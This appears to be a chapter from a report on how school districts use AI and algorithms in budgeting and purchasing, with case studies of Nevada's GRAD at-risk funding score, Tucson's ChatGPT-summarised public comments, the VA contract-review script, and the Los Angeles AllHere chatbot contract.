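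Clark County, the Nevada district that includes Las Vegas, had a much larger shortfall in autumn 2026. *Lombardo approves emergency funding for districts struggling with enrollment dips* (Hernández, 2026) reports that the district lost more than 10,000 students in a year, and with them more than $100 million in state funding. It had already cut $50 million in anticipation. In September it announced another $51.6 million in cuts, $29.1 million from schools and $22.5 million from the central office, because enrolment had fallen further than projected and staff pay had cost more than expected. Ten days later, the governor signed an emergency regulation that let the state fund districts at the figures approved in 2025, and the superintendent said the district no longer needed to eliminate positions that school year.

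Hernández does not report that AI produced the forecast, but anyone could check an AI model's forecast the same way, by subtracting the count from the projection. That comparison cannot show whether schools should have borne 56% of the cut or whether the state was right to cover the loss.

A district can use the same test before it buys forecasting software, by running the product on past years and comparing the errors with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that enrolment will change by the same percentage as last year. If the product is no better than the rule, it isn't worth much. Even a good model should give a range, so someone still has to decide which figure to budget on, and a finance officer who gives the board a single number has already made that decision. A high figure risks cuts after the school year has begun, while a low one risks cutting posts in spring that the district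 could have kept.

A budget's priorities are easier to see when trustees reject it. In Nye County, Nevada, trustees turned down proposals that would have cut school social workers, after dozens of people came to a meeting or wrote to object. KTNV's *Nye County school leaders release 3rd budget proposal after previous outcry* describes the next version, released shortly before the state's June deadline, which still cut two of the social worker positions. Software could have correctly calculated the savings from every version, but that would not have settled the disagreement over what to cut.

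A plan made by optimisation software can combine a forecast and a priority without showing them separately. In August 2023, Jefferson County Public Schools in Louisville, Kentucky, was short of bus drivers and began the school year with routes that the company AlphaRoute had helped design to need fewer drivers. On the first day, some children did not get home until nearly 10 p.m., and the district cancelled classes for about a week. Using fewer drivers was a priority, but the time a bus needs to load 40 small children and reach the next stop is a forecast, which a district can test by driving a sample of routes at the right time of day. An official who only reviews the plan on a screen will see that every route fits its timetable, but the timetable depends on the same estimates.

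### Nevada's graduation-risk score

Nevada was the first US state to use a machine-learning score in its school funding formula. The state pays districts and charter schools a base amount for every student, then adds a percentage, called a weight, for students in certain groups. In fiscal 2025 the weights were 45% for English learners, 35% for students at risk of not graduating on time and 12% for gifted students. The state funds special education separately. If a student qualifies for more than one weight, the state pays only the largest.

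Tanner, Krausen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*, an evaluation by the research organisation WestEd, explain how the state counts at-risk students:

1. Software from Infinite Campus, the company that supplies Nevada's student records system, analyses about 70 data points on each student, covering academic performance, attendance, behaviour, home and economic stability. It compares the student with similar students in earlier years and produces a GRAD score, short for Graduation Related Analytic Data.
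2. Around 1 October, the state finds the score that separates the lowest fifth of students from the rest.
3. It removes students who already attract money as English learners or through special education.
4. In the following school year, each remaining student brings an extra 35% of the base amount. In fiscal 2025 that was $9,414 × 0.35, or just under $3,295.

Only the first step uses machine learning. *A State Uses AI to Determine School Funding* (Lieberman, 2024) reports that GRAD scores run from 50 to 150 and that the cut-off in the first year was 72. A school therefore received about $3,100 that year for a student who scored 72 and nothing for one who scored 73. David Knight, a school finance researcher at the University of Washington, told Lieberman he would have preferred a weight that shrank gradually as scores rose.

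The company's software labels the lowest 5% of students as high risk and the next 15% as medium risk. Its founder, Charlie Kratsch, said states could set their own thresholds and that the company was not qualified to advise on them. Nevada chose to use the company's labels and funded both groups, which together make up the lowest fifth of students. State law also sets the limit at a fifth. *NRS 387.1211* of the Nevada Revised Statutes defines an at-risk pupil as one in the fifth most in need of help to graduate. The State Board of Education chooses how to measure that need, so it could replace the GRAD score but could not change the limit.

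Moving the cutoff by one percentile would add or remove roughly 3,150 students, assuming the same share attracted money in other ways. At the 2025 rate, that is about $10 million a year. The software can rank students near the cutoff, but legislators have to decide whether to spend another $10 million on them.

### Why the number of eligible students fell

The change reduced the number of students counted as at risk. The 2022 version of *NRS 387.1211* covered anyone eligible for free or reduced-price lunch, unless the State Board prescribed another measure. Lieberman reported that the number fell from 288,000 in 2022–23 to 63,000 the next year, or from nearly 60% of the state's students to 13%.

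Other published baselines differ. Some accounts put the earlier number at over 270,000, and the Nevada Independent reported that the new number was about a quarter of the old one, which implies an old number of around 250,000. These figures all seem to use the lunch-based definition, probably with different count dates or exclusions. *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage*, from Educate Nevada Now, an advocacy group that opposes the current method, projects a total of almost 70,000 for 2020. That figure must use a much narrower definition, so comparing it with today's 60,000 or so would make the change look trivial.

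The dates can also be confusing. Tanner and colleagues put the 63,047 eligible students in 2022/23, but Lieberman gives 288,000 for that year. The two sources are describing the same students. Nevada bases the weights on the previous year's count, so students counted in October 2022 brought in funding in 2023–24.

The cut-off accounts for most of the fall. A fifth of Nevada's 485,000 students is 97,000, and removing those who attract money in other ways leaves about 63,000. If the state had ranked students by family income and funded the lowest fifth, the total would have been similar. The GRAD score determined only which students were in that fifth, though that matters a great deal to their schools.

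State officials chose the narrower definition partly because lunch eligibility had become a poor guide to need. Federal rules let a school offer free meals to everyone once more than a quarter of its students qualify, and officials expected lunch eligibility to cover 380,000 students the following year. Megan Peterson, a deputy superintendent at the state education department, told Lieberman that the broad definition left less than $200 to $300 per student, too little to pay for any service.

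Under the new definition, the amount was $3,137 per student. Dividing the same money among 63,000 students instead of 288,000 would have raised the amount from $300 to only about $1,370, so the state must also have put considerably more money into the at-risk weight.

Some schools still fared badly. At Mater Academy of Nevada, a group of three charter schools with nearly 4,000 students, the number of at-risk students fell from roughly 1,700 to 45. Its extra funding would have dropped from about $510,000, at $300 per at-risk student, to $141,000, at $3,137 each. Renee Fairless, who runs the schools, was considering cuts to tutoring and subsidised college classes.

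### What WestEd found

Tanner and colleagues first checked whether the score identifies the students people would expect based on other measures. The table compares at-risk students with everyone else in 2023/24.

| Characteristic | At-risk students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for free or reduced-price lunch | 96% | 79% |
| Directly certified as low-income | 74% | 34% |
| English learners | 21% | 13% |
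| In special education | 20% | 11% |
| Lowest level in state English test | 60% | 26% |
| Lowest level in state maths test | 70% | 32% |

Direct certification means that a student automatically qualifies for free meals because the family takes part in a public assistance programme. It is the most informative poverty measure here, since nearly everyone is eligible for subsidised lunches. The test results are weaker support than they look, because the software calculates the score partly from academic performance.

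Most at-risk students are poor, but only 36% of poor students (those directly certified) counted as at risk, according to the minutes of Nevada's Commission on School Funding (2025), an advisory body that monitors the formula.

None of this tests whether the score predicts graduation, which Tanner and colleagues explicitly assumed. Infinite Campus has told the state that its predictions are right about 95% of the time. About 19% of Nevada students do not graduate on time, so a program that predicted that every student would graduate on time would be right about 81% of the time. The company's figure is higher, but it does not show how many struggling students the score misses or whether it errs more often for some groups.

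The state could test the scores by comparing them with graduation results for students who were in eleventh grade in October 2022 and due to graduate in 2024. Scores for younger students are harder to check because a third grader from the same autumn is not due to graduate until 2032. Kratsch acknowledged that predictions are also less reliable for younger children and for students who have just arrived from another state. Extra help, if it works, will make some correct warnings look wrong, so the test would have to account for who received it.

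### Students who gained and lost the weight

Of the 63,047 students eligible in the first year, 47% were no longer eligible a year later, although the total fell by only 3.6%.

| Reason for the change | Lost eligibility | Gained eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| GRAD score rose or fell across the line | 16,984 (27%) | 19,055 (30%) |
| Left or entered Nevada's public schools | 10,428 (17%) | 7,361 (12%) |
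| Moved to or from other funding | 1,996 (3%) | 738 (1%) |
| Total | 29,408 (47%) | 27,154 (43%) |

The state recalculates the lowest fifth every year, so the total can change only when enrolment changes or more students qualify for other funding. The total would also be steady if a random lottery filled a fifth of the places, so the small change in it is not evidence that the score is stable.

Some turnover is unavoidable because students graduate or move away. Under direct certification, 28% of students would also have lost eligibility. But only 12% would have lost it because their certification changed, compared with 27% who lost it because their GRAD score crossed the eligibility cutoff.

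Educate Nevada Now argues that the formula unfairly penalizes students who improve with extra help, because they then lose the money that paid for it. That probably happens, but WestEd's figures do not show how often. Because the cut-off is relative, a student can also lose eligibility without improving if other students' scores fall. Infinite Campus retrains its model about once a year, which could itself change scores. Some students just below the cut-off will also cross it by chance, as with Houston's teacher ratings.

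These movements nearly cancelled out in Clark County, which had 85% of the state's eligible students and lost a net 49 of its 53,670. Washoe County, which includes Reno, lost 1,833 of 5,057, or 36%. Changes in GRAD scores accounted for 981 of these losses, and the rest came from students moving or qualifying for other funding. At the 2025 rate, funding for 1,833 students comes to about $6 million, enough for 60 teachers if each costs $100,000 in pay and benefits. With direct certification, Washoe's count would have fallen by 7%.

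Small districts had some of the largest percentage swings. Douglas County lost 43% of its 171 eligible students, while Lincoln County started with 43 and gained 27. Swings this large make it hard to run a stable tutoring programme, though a district can reduce the effect by keeping a reserve or by not using money from the weight to fund permanent posts.

### The dispute over targeting

WestEd argues that the score is useful because it can distinguish between students in the same broad category. California gives districts extra money for every child in foster care. Nevada's method could restrict that money to foster children who are also struggling at school, so that each of them would receive more from a limited budget. Tanner and colleagues conclude that an indicator linked to graduation will direct money towards improving graduation better than a single demographic category would. They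 also warn that funding is less stable when it is based on a smaller group.

A student who is unlikely to graduate may not be the one who benefits most from additional spending. WestEd's report offers tentative evidence of this. The researchers compared schools just above and just below the score that triggers the state's lowest rating, which brings a package of extra support. In Clark County, the low rating raised maths scores by 0.33 standard deviations for all students, but by only 0.20 for at-risk students. The support went to whole schools, so the study does not measure the effect of at-risk funding. Knight told Lieberman that no research shows how much more it costs to educate a student with a score of 72 than one with a higher score, so the 35% weight is a judgement.

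Critics object to the secrecy as well as the cut-off. The outline of the method is public, and an educational technology professor who reviewed the company's 2019 white paper for Lieberman thought it largely sound. How much each factor counts is not public. The Nevada Independent reported that some principals did not know what the factors were, and so might not have been entering the right data. A principal who finds a mistake in an attendance record can correct it, but cannot tell whether the correction will move the student below the cut-off.

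Race and gender were among the factors in 2024, although the company was considering removing them. In testimony to the commission, Educate Nevada Now (2024) described a principal who had two students with identical factors except for gender, and only the boy received the weight. Statewide, 24% of boys and 17% of girls counted as at risk. Using gender might make the forecast more accurate if boys graduate less often, but that would not settle whether a school should receive less for a girl with the same record.

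The score also identified 46% of Black students and 9% of White students as at risk. As with a hiring tool's impact ratio, the gap alone does not show whether the predictions are biased; the state would need error rates for each group. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows mathematically that relative gaps between groups can widen when an agency ranks people and serves them from the top until the money runs out. Suppose half of each of two groups is in the top two risk tiers, but 20% of one group and 5% of the other are in the highest tier. If the agency can fund both tiers, the groups receive help at the same rate, but if it can fund only the highest, the first group is four times as likely to receive help. The paper's model contains no bias within tiers, so auditing the score for bias would not remove the effect.

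Educate Nevada Now would use direct certification instead, which anyone can verify and which has no fixed limit. According to Commission on School Funding minutes from December 2025, most other states define at-risk students mainly by family poverty. But about 140,000 Nevada students are directly certified, and dividing the money for 60,000 students among them would give each about $1,400 instead of $3,295. The state would have to spend more or give each student less, and it would face that choice even if it stopped using AI altogether.

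### What the funding commission has decided

On 22 March 2024, the commission voted to recommend removing the fifth from the law and letting the State Board decide every two years how many students should qualify. Only the legislature can change the statute. More than two years later, the commission's slides for *Bill Draft Request* (2026) still listed the change as one of four possible subjects for the single bill the commission may request.

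A subcommittee of the Nevada State Board of Education (2025) has meanwhile looked for another definition. At a meeting that August, outside experts advised it to balance precision with transparency and avoid relying too much on opaque algorithms. The four models it was considering would have identified about 10% to 20% of 120,000 directly certified students, or 12,000 to 24,000. A more transparent rule could therefore help even fewer students than the GRAD score does.

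In February 2026, the commission supported letting students receive more than one funding weight, except for special education, if the state provides extra money. The commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 3 April record that its at-risk group was waiting for data on what the current funding achieves before recommending changes. At the same meeting, members voted unanimously to base all funding on a single count day in the current year and to protect districts from enrolment losses beyond 3%.

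The new count day would replace quarterly adjustments to base funding and let districts settle their staffing early in the year. But districts would lose the year's notice they now get of a fall in at-risk students. A district like Washoe might discover a 36% drop after its teachers had started work, and a limit on enrolment losses may not cover it. In November, The Nevada Independent's *What's behind Nevada's K-12 funding crisis, and how can it be fixed?* (2026) reported that officials were still working on ways to end sharp swings in funding.

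### Tucson's summary of public comments

A summary can affect a budget decision even if it contains no score or forecast. In 2026, Tucson Unified School District in Arizona proposed closing seven schools and hired a consultant, Bill de la Cruz, for $75,000 to advise officials and collect the community's views. He held four sessions in September, three in person and one online. On 27 October he reported five main concerns to the board: quality of instruction, safety and culture, specialised programmes, transport and student support.

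Board member Jennifer Eckstrom said the presentation seemed to include only positive feedback and asked to see more of what people had said. At a later meeting, her colleague Sadie Shaw said the consultant had told her he used ChatGPT to synthesise the comments, and the Arizona Daily Star reported gasps from the audience.

Shaw worried that ChatGPT might have left out criticism. Members could not tell from the presentation, which gave them the themes but not the full set of comments. Nobody has shown that anything was missing. But even an accurate list of topics can leave out what people think about them. "Transport" could mean that parents want a later bus, or that closing a school would leave their children with a dangerous walk.

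Shaw was better placed than most members to notice an omission because she had attended every session and taken notes. She said many comments were repeats and she had easily picked out the main points herself. Her notes gave her independent evidence, but did not cover what people wrote at tables where she was not sitting.

Board president Ravi Shah thought the use of AI was appropriate. Hundreds of people had come, far more than he expected, and ChatGPT had only drawn themes from their comments. He considered this a good use of staff time and technology. De la Cruz said AI tools had organised the comments, compared sessions and drafted preliminary themes, while he relied on professional judgement to interpret them. Superintendent Gabriel Trujillo also supported the practice as a way to work more efficiently.

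Shah's defence is reasonable but incomplete. ChatGPT did not choose the schools, and a person summarising hundreds of comments by hand could also have left out the angry ones. Members still needed a way to check the summary before the closure vote, which the district had scheduled for 8 December. The consultant could have given them every comment with names removed and listed the comment numbers under each theme. A member could then have read 60 comments chosen at random. If the summary had omitted a concern that appeared in 5% of the comments, that sample would have had about a 95% chance of including it.

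## Buying goods and services, and buying AI

AI can enter a district as part of a service bought for another reason, as Tucson found when its consultant used ChatGPT. Districts also buy AI products outright, and a purchasing office can use AI itself to compare bids and read contracts. In each case, the district has most of its bargaining power before it signs. Afterwards, its staff can usually inspect only what the contract allows.

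### From stating a need to renewing the contract

A large purchase goes through roughly seven steps. Software can help with all of them, but at each step a named person should do something the software can't do for them.

| Step | What AI can do | What a named person should do |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the need | Classify past spending, find duplicate purchases | Confirm that the district needs the product |
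| Requesting bids | Draft the specification | Check that it does not exclude suitable products |
| Scoring | Find missing documents, summarise bids, suggest scores | Declare any conflict of interest, read the bids and score them |
| Board approval | Draft the staff report | Sign the report and answer the board's questions |
| Contract | Flag missing or unusual clauses | Read the full text and sign |
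| Payment | Match invoices to orders and deliveries | Confirm that the goods arrived and the work was done |
| Renewal | Track deadlines and count users | Decide whether to keep the product |

Classifying past spending is probably the safest of these uses, because a misclassified entry is easy to correct and rarely hurts anyone. The software sorts thousands of ledger entries into categories, and the purchasing office may then discover that nine schools pay separately for the same reading program.

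User counts are helpful at renewal but need more care. Stateline's *Schools spend billions on AI* (2026) cites a report by Instructure, the company behind the Canvas learning platform, which found that the average district had 3,001 digital tools available but the average student or educator used just four. The figures come from launches through Canvas, so they probably miss tools that people opened in other ways. A tool may also have few users because few people need it, as with a reading aid for three blind students.

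WLRN's *OIG says Broward Schools staff misled board on purchase of laptops* (2026) describes an inspector general's investigation of three requests for bids that the school district in Broward County, Florida, issued between September 2023 and October 2024. HP won the first round, but staff recommended cancelling it because the request had not included Chromebooks as an option, and the runner-up was preparing to protest. A language model might have detected the omission by comparing the draft with the laptops already in schools, but someone in the district would still have had to decide whether schools wanted Chromebooks.

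The company that won the distribution contract in the third round had submitted a document that the inspector general alleges was forged. An AI summary of the bid would have repeated the document's contents. To check the document, staff would have had to contact its supposed issuer. The inspector general also concluded that staff had misled the board but had not committed misconduct or gross mismanagement. Trustees rely on the staff report when they vote, so the report, whether drafted by a person or a chatbot, should include each evaluator's scores and the reasons for cancelling any earlier round.

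When staff score bids, software is most useful for questions that have a right answer, such as whether a bid includes proof of insurance. The points for price are also simple arithmetic. Under a common formula, the lowest bid gets all of them and the others get a share:

price points = maximum points × (lowest price / bidder's price)

If price is worth 30 points, bids of $400,000 and $500,000 score 30 and 24. If the software misreads the second bid as $5 million, its score drops to 2.4, which could easily decide the contract. A clerk can prevent this by copying the totals from the signed price sheets.

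A vendor's training plan is harder to judge. As with job applications, the software should assess each bid separately, and evaluators should record their own scores before seeing the software's. Since a bid can run to hundreds of pages, evaluators will be tempted to read the summary instead of the whole bid.

Software can hold payment on invoices that don't match an order and a delivery record. Boston 25 News' *Investigation finds Boston Public Schools improperly spent more than $867K* reports on practices between 2019 and 2024 that this check might have caught. According to the Massachusetts inspector general, the district used invoices on existing but unrelated contracts to pay vendors it owed money, and bought books without competition although they were widely available elsewhere. The district says it has since hired new purchasing leaders and cut back on such deals.

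The inspector general also found that approvals took so long that staff cut corners to get vendors paid. Requiring another signature on every invoice could make that worse. A district would do better to pay matching invoices quickly and use the time saved to examine the rest.

Districts have published very little about using AI for any of these steps. Purchasing was not among the five most common uses of generative AI in the EdWeek survey of operations, and no district appears to have published how many contract clauses its software missed or how often the software's bid scores matched those of staff. Any claim that AI improves school purchasing is therefore unsupported by measured results. The most detailed evidence on contract analysis comes from a federal agency.

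### The Veterans Affairs contract review

In February 2025, an executive order gave US federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, had tens of thousands of contracts. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, assigned Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, to sort them. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained his code and the list it produced. Lavingia told ProPublica that he had finished a first version on his second day.

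The script worked in three steps:

1. It took the first 10,000 characters of a contract, or about 2,500 words.
2. It had an OpenAI model extract the contract number, the total value and other details from that text.
3. It showed the model the same text again and asked whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel.

The instructions told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag services that VA staff could easily take over. They also told it to flag diversity programmes and to consider whether prices were reasonable. They did not define terms such as "core medical/benefits", list the services that federal law requires, or give normal prices for comparison.

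The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged internet service for VA offices because the service was several steps removed from patient care and staff could supposedly provide it themselves. ProPublica found that the model also recommended canceling a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely, even though it had filled in every field for that contract as "not found".

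These mistakes need different remedies. The VA could have taken the contract values from a public spending database, without AI. Even without the database, anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen the same figure about 1,100 times, adding up to about $37 billion. The extract was short partly because the VA had an older model under contract that could accept only a limited amount of text. Other OpenAI models could accept more than 50 times as much. But even the full text would not have shown whether the VA had spare technicians to inspect its lifts.

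DOGE staff made matters worse when they refined the instructions. ProPublica found that the only clarifications prompted by past errors addressed cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. A finance office that corrects its software only for finding too little waste will also bias it toward flagging spending as waste.

VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz defended the process, saying the department cancelled or reduced contracts only after multiple reviews by employees, including contracting experts and senior staff. Lavingia said that VA staff had corrected the wrong values, that no contract ended without human review, and that he would never recommend running his code and following its output without question.

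That review is hard to judge because the VA has not published how many flagged contracts its reviewers kept. Without that number, outsiders cannot estimate what share of the tool's errors the reviewers caught. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research, but this does not prove that the tool caused the cancellations or that the reviewers were wrong. The VA put total cancellations at nearly 600, while Democratic members of a Senate committee later counted 655 and said the VA's lists contained significant errors, as ProPublica reported.

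Some VA employees said they could not see who made the final decisions. One recalled having a few hours to justify keeping a service, and an internal email limited justifications to 255 characters, about 40 words. Both limits predate Lavingia's tool, so they are not direct evidence of how reviewers treated his list. If the same limits still applied, a manager would have had about two sentences to explain why a hospital needs its ceiling lifts.

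A district could make a smaller version of the same mistake when it tracks renewals. Suppose a contract renews on 1 July unless the district gives 60 days' notice, which makes 2 May the last day to cancel. An amendment at the back changes the notice period to 90 days, which moves the deadline to 2 April. Software that reads only the opening pages will set its reminder a month late, and the district will pay for another year.

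Before relying on such software, the purchasing office could run it on 50 contracts that staff have already read in full and check its values, dates and notice periods against theirs. Even if it made no mistakes on those 50, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, so a person should still read the most expensive contracts in full.

### Los Angeles and AllHere

Reading the contract carefully does not protect a district if the vendor collapses. AllHere, a Boston company founded in 2016, began by texting parents to improve their children's attendance, then moved into AI chatbots. In 2023, the Los Angeles Unified School District, the second-largest in the country, agreed to pay AllHere up to $6.2 million for a chatbot to give students and families personal guidance. Top district leaders had received an invitation to meet AllHere's chief executive and a consultant months before the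 board approved the contract, according to *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (Keierleber and Moore, 2026).

Superintendent Alberto Carvalho unveiled the chatbot, called Ed, in March 2024. About three months later, the district stopped working with AllHere after paying it $3 million, according to the Associated Press' *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search* (2026). AllHere had furloughed nearly all its employees, and its chief executive had left. The district never deployed Ed widely.

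AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. In November, federal prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A charismatic L.A. educator, a connected consultant and the FBI probe* (2026), they allege that she obtained nearly $10 million from investors by inflating the company's revenue and customer numbers. She has pleaded not guilty.

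On 25 February 2026, the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office, along with the Florida home of Debra Kerr, a sales consultant who had worked with AllHere. The board placed Carvalho on paid leave two days later, and he resigned on 21 June. Blume (2026) reported in *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation* that prosecutors had charged neither him nor Kerr.

Carvalho denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him as of early August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Letters reveal the internal threats that ended Carvalho's LAUSD tenure* (2026). The newspaper obtained a letter dated 8 June in which the board gave grounds for dismissing him, including undisclosed gifts, outside income and travel. His lawyers acknowledged that he might have left items off his disclosure forms but called the letter legally and factually deficient. Diario Las Américas'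 *Acusan a exjefe escolar de Los Ángeles de eludir controles del distrito*, which relied on other outlets' reporting, adds that the letter accused him of failing to declare a 2023 trip to the White House paid for by AllHere, and that his lawyers rejected or explained the letter's allegations.

### What is known about the vetting

The district told EdSource, an education news site, that it had run a "rigorous and competitive" request for proposals and that no existing product did what it wanted. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reported that court records, including Kerr's testimony in the bankruptcy case, indicate that she worked to help AllHere win the contract. Carvalho has denied being personally involved in choosing the company. None of these accounts explains how the evaluators checked AllHere's finances or its claims about other customers.

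The federal inquiry has not publicly answered these questions either. The Los Angeles Times' *Carvalho's big bet on AI imploded at L.A. schools* (2026) reported that the search warrant affidavits were sealed, and it cited unnamed sources to connect the searches to the chatbot contract. Federal authorities had still not publicly made that connection in August, according to WLRN's *Newly-released letters show L.A. school board moved to fire Alberto Carvalho* (2026). Carvalho's lawyers say the district's earlier inquiries into AllHere cleared him of misconduct. It therefore remains unproven that anyone improperly influenced the selection.

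It is also uncertain whether better vetting would have prevented the loss. If the prosecutors are right, AllHere used its figures to deceive investors who had their own money at stake. A district might have been deceived too, although it could have called several supposed customers and asked how they used the product.

Accounts of what happened to student data also differ in certainty. *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, states as fact that a Los Angeles start-up misused student data. Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino (2026), in *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure*, attribute the concerns about AllHere to a company whistleblower.

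The experts they interviewed recommended involving several people in vetting, testing a product with a small group of users first, and not relying on a recommendation from someone the superintendent trusts. The experts also said that AI tools often work best on narrowly defined problems. Ed was supposed to work in several languages, answer questions about grades, improve attendance and raise achievement. A district that first bought a tool just to answer questions about grades could have found out much sooner, and for less money, whether the company could deliver.

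### A scorer with an alleged interest in the winner

Los Angeles Unified has also had trouble with people scoring bids, in a case unrelated to AllHere. In April 2026 the district sued Hong Peng, a former technology manager, the technology company Innive, and Gautham Sampath, whom the complaint describes as Innive's chief executive. The district alleges that Peng gave Innive's bids her highest scores while she had an undisclosed financial relationship with Sampath (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Tries to Reclaim $22 Million After Alleged Money-Laundering Scheme*). It says she received more than $3 million in kickbacks, and it wants to recover $22 million in payments.

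Peng and Sampath have pleaded not guilty to related criminal charges. Peng's lawyer declined to comment on the lawsuit, and Sampath's lawyer has said his client competently provided all the contracted services.

The district already had a conflict-of-interest check. According to the lawsuit, Peng signed certifications that she had no financial connection to Innive's staff. A signed form makes it easier to hold someone responsible later, but someone has to check the form against other evidence, such as company registrations and outside employment, to find a false statement.

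A second scorer helps, but not always enough. The complaint places Peng on a selection committee, so she was presumably not the only evaluator. In this invented example, the third evaluator secretly works for vendor B:

| Evaluator | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 76 |
| Second | 82 | 78 |
| Third | 76 | 86 |
| Average | 79.3 | 80.0 |
| Median | 80 | 78 |

Both honest evaluators prefer A, but B has the higher average score. The third evaluator's scores are not extreme enough to look suspicious. Using the median would give the contract to A, but it could also remove the influence of an honest specialist who had noticed a flaw the others missed. The purchasing office could instead ask evaluators to explain their scores in writing before the award whenever they disagree about who should win.

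An AI score might draw attention to this kind of disagreement, and vendors cannot pay kickbacks to software. But the score would be based on what vendors write about themselves, and it would not reveal a private payment to an evaluator. If Innive's bids were good, a language model might have scored them highly too.

The alleged scheme also continued long after the scoring. Peng allegedly approved Innive's time sheets and signed change orders, which alter the price or scope of an existing contract. One change order was worth nearly $3 million. Districts can reduce this risk by barring anyone who scores a bid from later approving extra payments to the winner. An ordinary database query can list employees who did both, so districts don't need AI to enforce the rule.

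In the end, people uncovered the alleged scheme. In April 2022, a former district employee who had gone to work for Innive told a member of the district's technology staff at a conference that Peng was working for Sampath. The staff member told his supervisor, who alerted the district's inspector general.

### Contract terms that make later oversight possible

Many of the checks described so far depend on the vendor's cooperation. A district may need permission to test rented hiring software with invented applicants, and Houston could not show its teachers how SAS had calculated their scores. A district can obtain testing and disclosure rights much more easily while vendors are still competing for the contract.

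| Term | What the contract should give the district | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to logs | Records of individual cases, in a format staff can search | Nobody can reconstruct a disputed decision |
| Notice of changes | Advance warning of a new model or feature, with time to test it | A tool that passed its test in May behaves differently in September |
| Testing and audit | Permission to run test cases and hire an independent auditor | The district has only the vendor's accuracy figures |
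| Data ownership | Control of inputs, outputs and chat logs, with limits on reuse | The vendor trains other products on district records |
| Exit | Return of the data, then certified deletion | Leaving costs more than keeping a poor product |
| Payment by milestone | Payment only after staff have tested each delivery | The district pays for work that never arrives |

The Federation of American Scientists proposes clauses on most of these subjects. It would also require vendors to disclose their subcontractors and hold them to equivalent data protections. This matters because AI vendors often send data to another company's model. A district should extend the disclosure duty to consultants, so that its board knows before a public meeting whether a consultant will use ChatGPT to summarise it.

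Audit rights need some detail to be useful. If a contract promises only "performance information", the vendor might send just a marketing brochure. The contract could instead let staff submit 500 test cases a year, get the results within ten days and share them with the board. If staff keep the cases and rerun them after each change to the model, they can see which outputs differ.

Notice helps a district less when it has no alternative. Google announced in 2026 that, from early 2027, schools would not be able to switch off AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its search results. Los Angeles Unified had barred students from using generative AI in class for the year, so it blocked the summaries on student devices with another company's filter, a step it called temporary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD blocks Google AI, despite tech giant's move to pressure schools*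 (2026). New York City's schools chancellor called Google's policy an ultimatum and said the city would consider other options.

Ideally, a contract would let the district keep the old version while it tests the new one, or leave without a penalty if it finds the change unacceptable. Few small districts could get these terms from Google on their own, but they can bargain together. In California, vendors can sign a common student-privacy agreement, and districts can search a database to see which vendors have signed. Stateline describes this as a way to avoid negotiating the same terms repeatedly. States could create similar agreements that cover testing rights and notice of changes for products that handle staff records.

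Paying by milestone limits how much a district can lose. Suppose a district with a $600,000 contract pays 10% for an approved design, 20% for a pilot that works in two schools, 40% when every school is using the product, and 30% after six months of reliable service. If the vendor fails after the pilot, the district has paid $180,000. If half the money had been due at signing, the district would have paid $300,000 before the vendor delivered anything.

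The milestones also have to deliver something usable. Los Angeles paid AllHere for services the company had provided, according to the Los Angeles Times, but ended up without a chatbot. When a vendor builds a custom product, the contract should therefore give the district the code and documentation another company would need to finish it. A third party can hold them in escrow and release them if the vendor closes.

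### Three purchasing checklists

A checklist can help a small purchasing office remember all this. The Southern Regional Education Board, a consortium of 16 states, published one in 2025 for schools buying and evaluating AI, according to Stateline. Leslie Eaves, who co-led the board's AI commission, advises districts to have adults test tools before students use them and to have teachers review AI-generated material before it reaches a class. The checklist is guidance, so districts can adapt or ignore it.

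The Federation of American Scientists wants states to make review compulsory for high-risk systems. Before buying one, a district would record:

- the problem it is meant to solve, and whether it replaces human judgement
- its error rates, who measured them and whether they had a financial interest in the sale
- any tests for discrimination
- who reviews the outputs and how people can appeal
- how the vendor stores and protects data
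- whether the product is safe enough to use.

The district would also publish an impact assessment before acquiring the system and report each year on errors, complaints and how often staff overrode it. Authorisation would expire after three years unless the district could show that the product was accurate and useful. An expiry date is a sensible safeguard against contracts being renewed through neglect. The override count would be more informative if the district also reported how many overrides were correct.

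Allentown, a large urban district in Pennsylvania, has its own two-phase review of AI programs, in which student safety and data security are non-negotiable. Vendors must agree that user data and chat logs remain the district's exclusive property, and must state explicitly that they will not sell student data or use it to train AI models. These conditions are narrower than the Federation's proposals but easier to apply, because a purchasing officer can check a contract for a clause much more quickly than they can test whether a product discriminates. Superintendent Carol Birks told Stateline that her district had built the capacity to do this work but would still welcome state guidance.

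A pilot can help show whether a product works, which a clause on data ownership cannot. Sumner County, Tennessee, tested an AI literacy tool for five days in one sixth-grade classroom, then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms, leaving the other half for comparison. Stateline does not report any reading results. A purchasing office could test invoice-matching software the same way, using it for half of the district's schools for a term and then comparing errors, payment times and staff hours between the two halves.

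Nobody appears to have compared purchases made with and without any of these checklists. The Federation's version has gaps for a district buying software for its own offices. Its examples of high-risk uses, such as discipline, grading and placement, all concern students, so a tool that ranks job applicants could go unreviewed unless the district adds employment to the list. Its questions cover conflicts of interest among the people who validated a product, but not among the people scoring the bids. None of the questions would have required Los Angeles to find out whether AllHere had enough money to finish the job.

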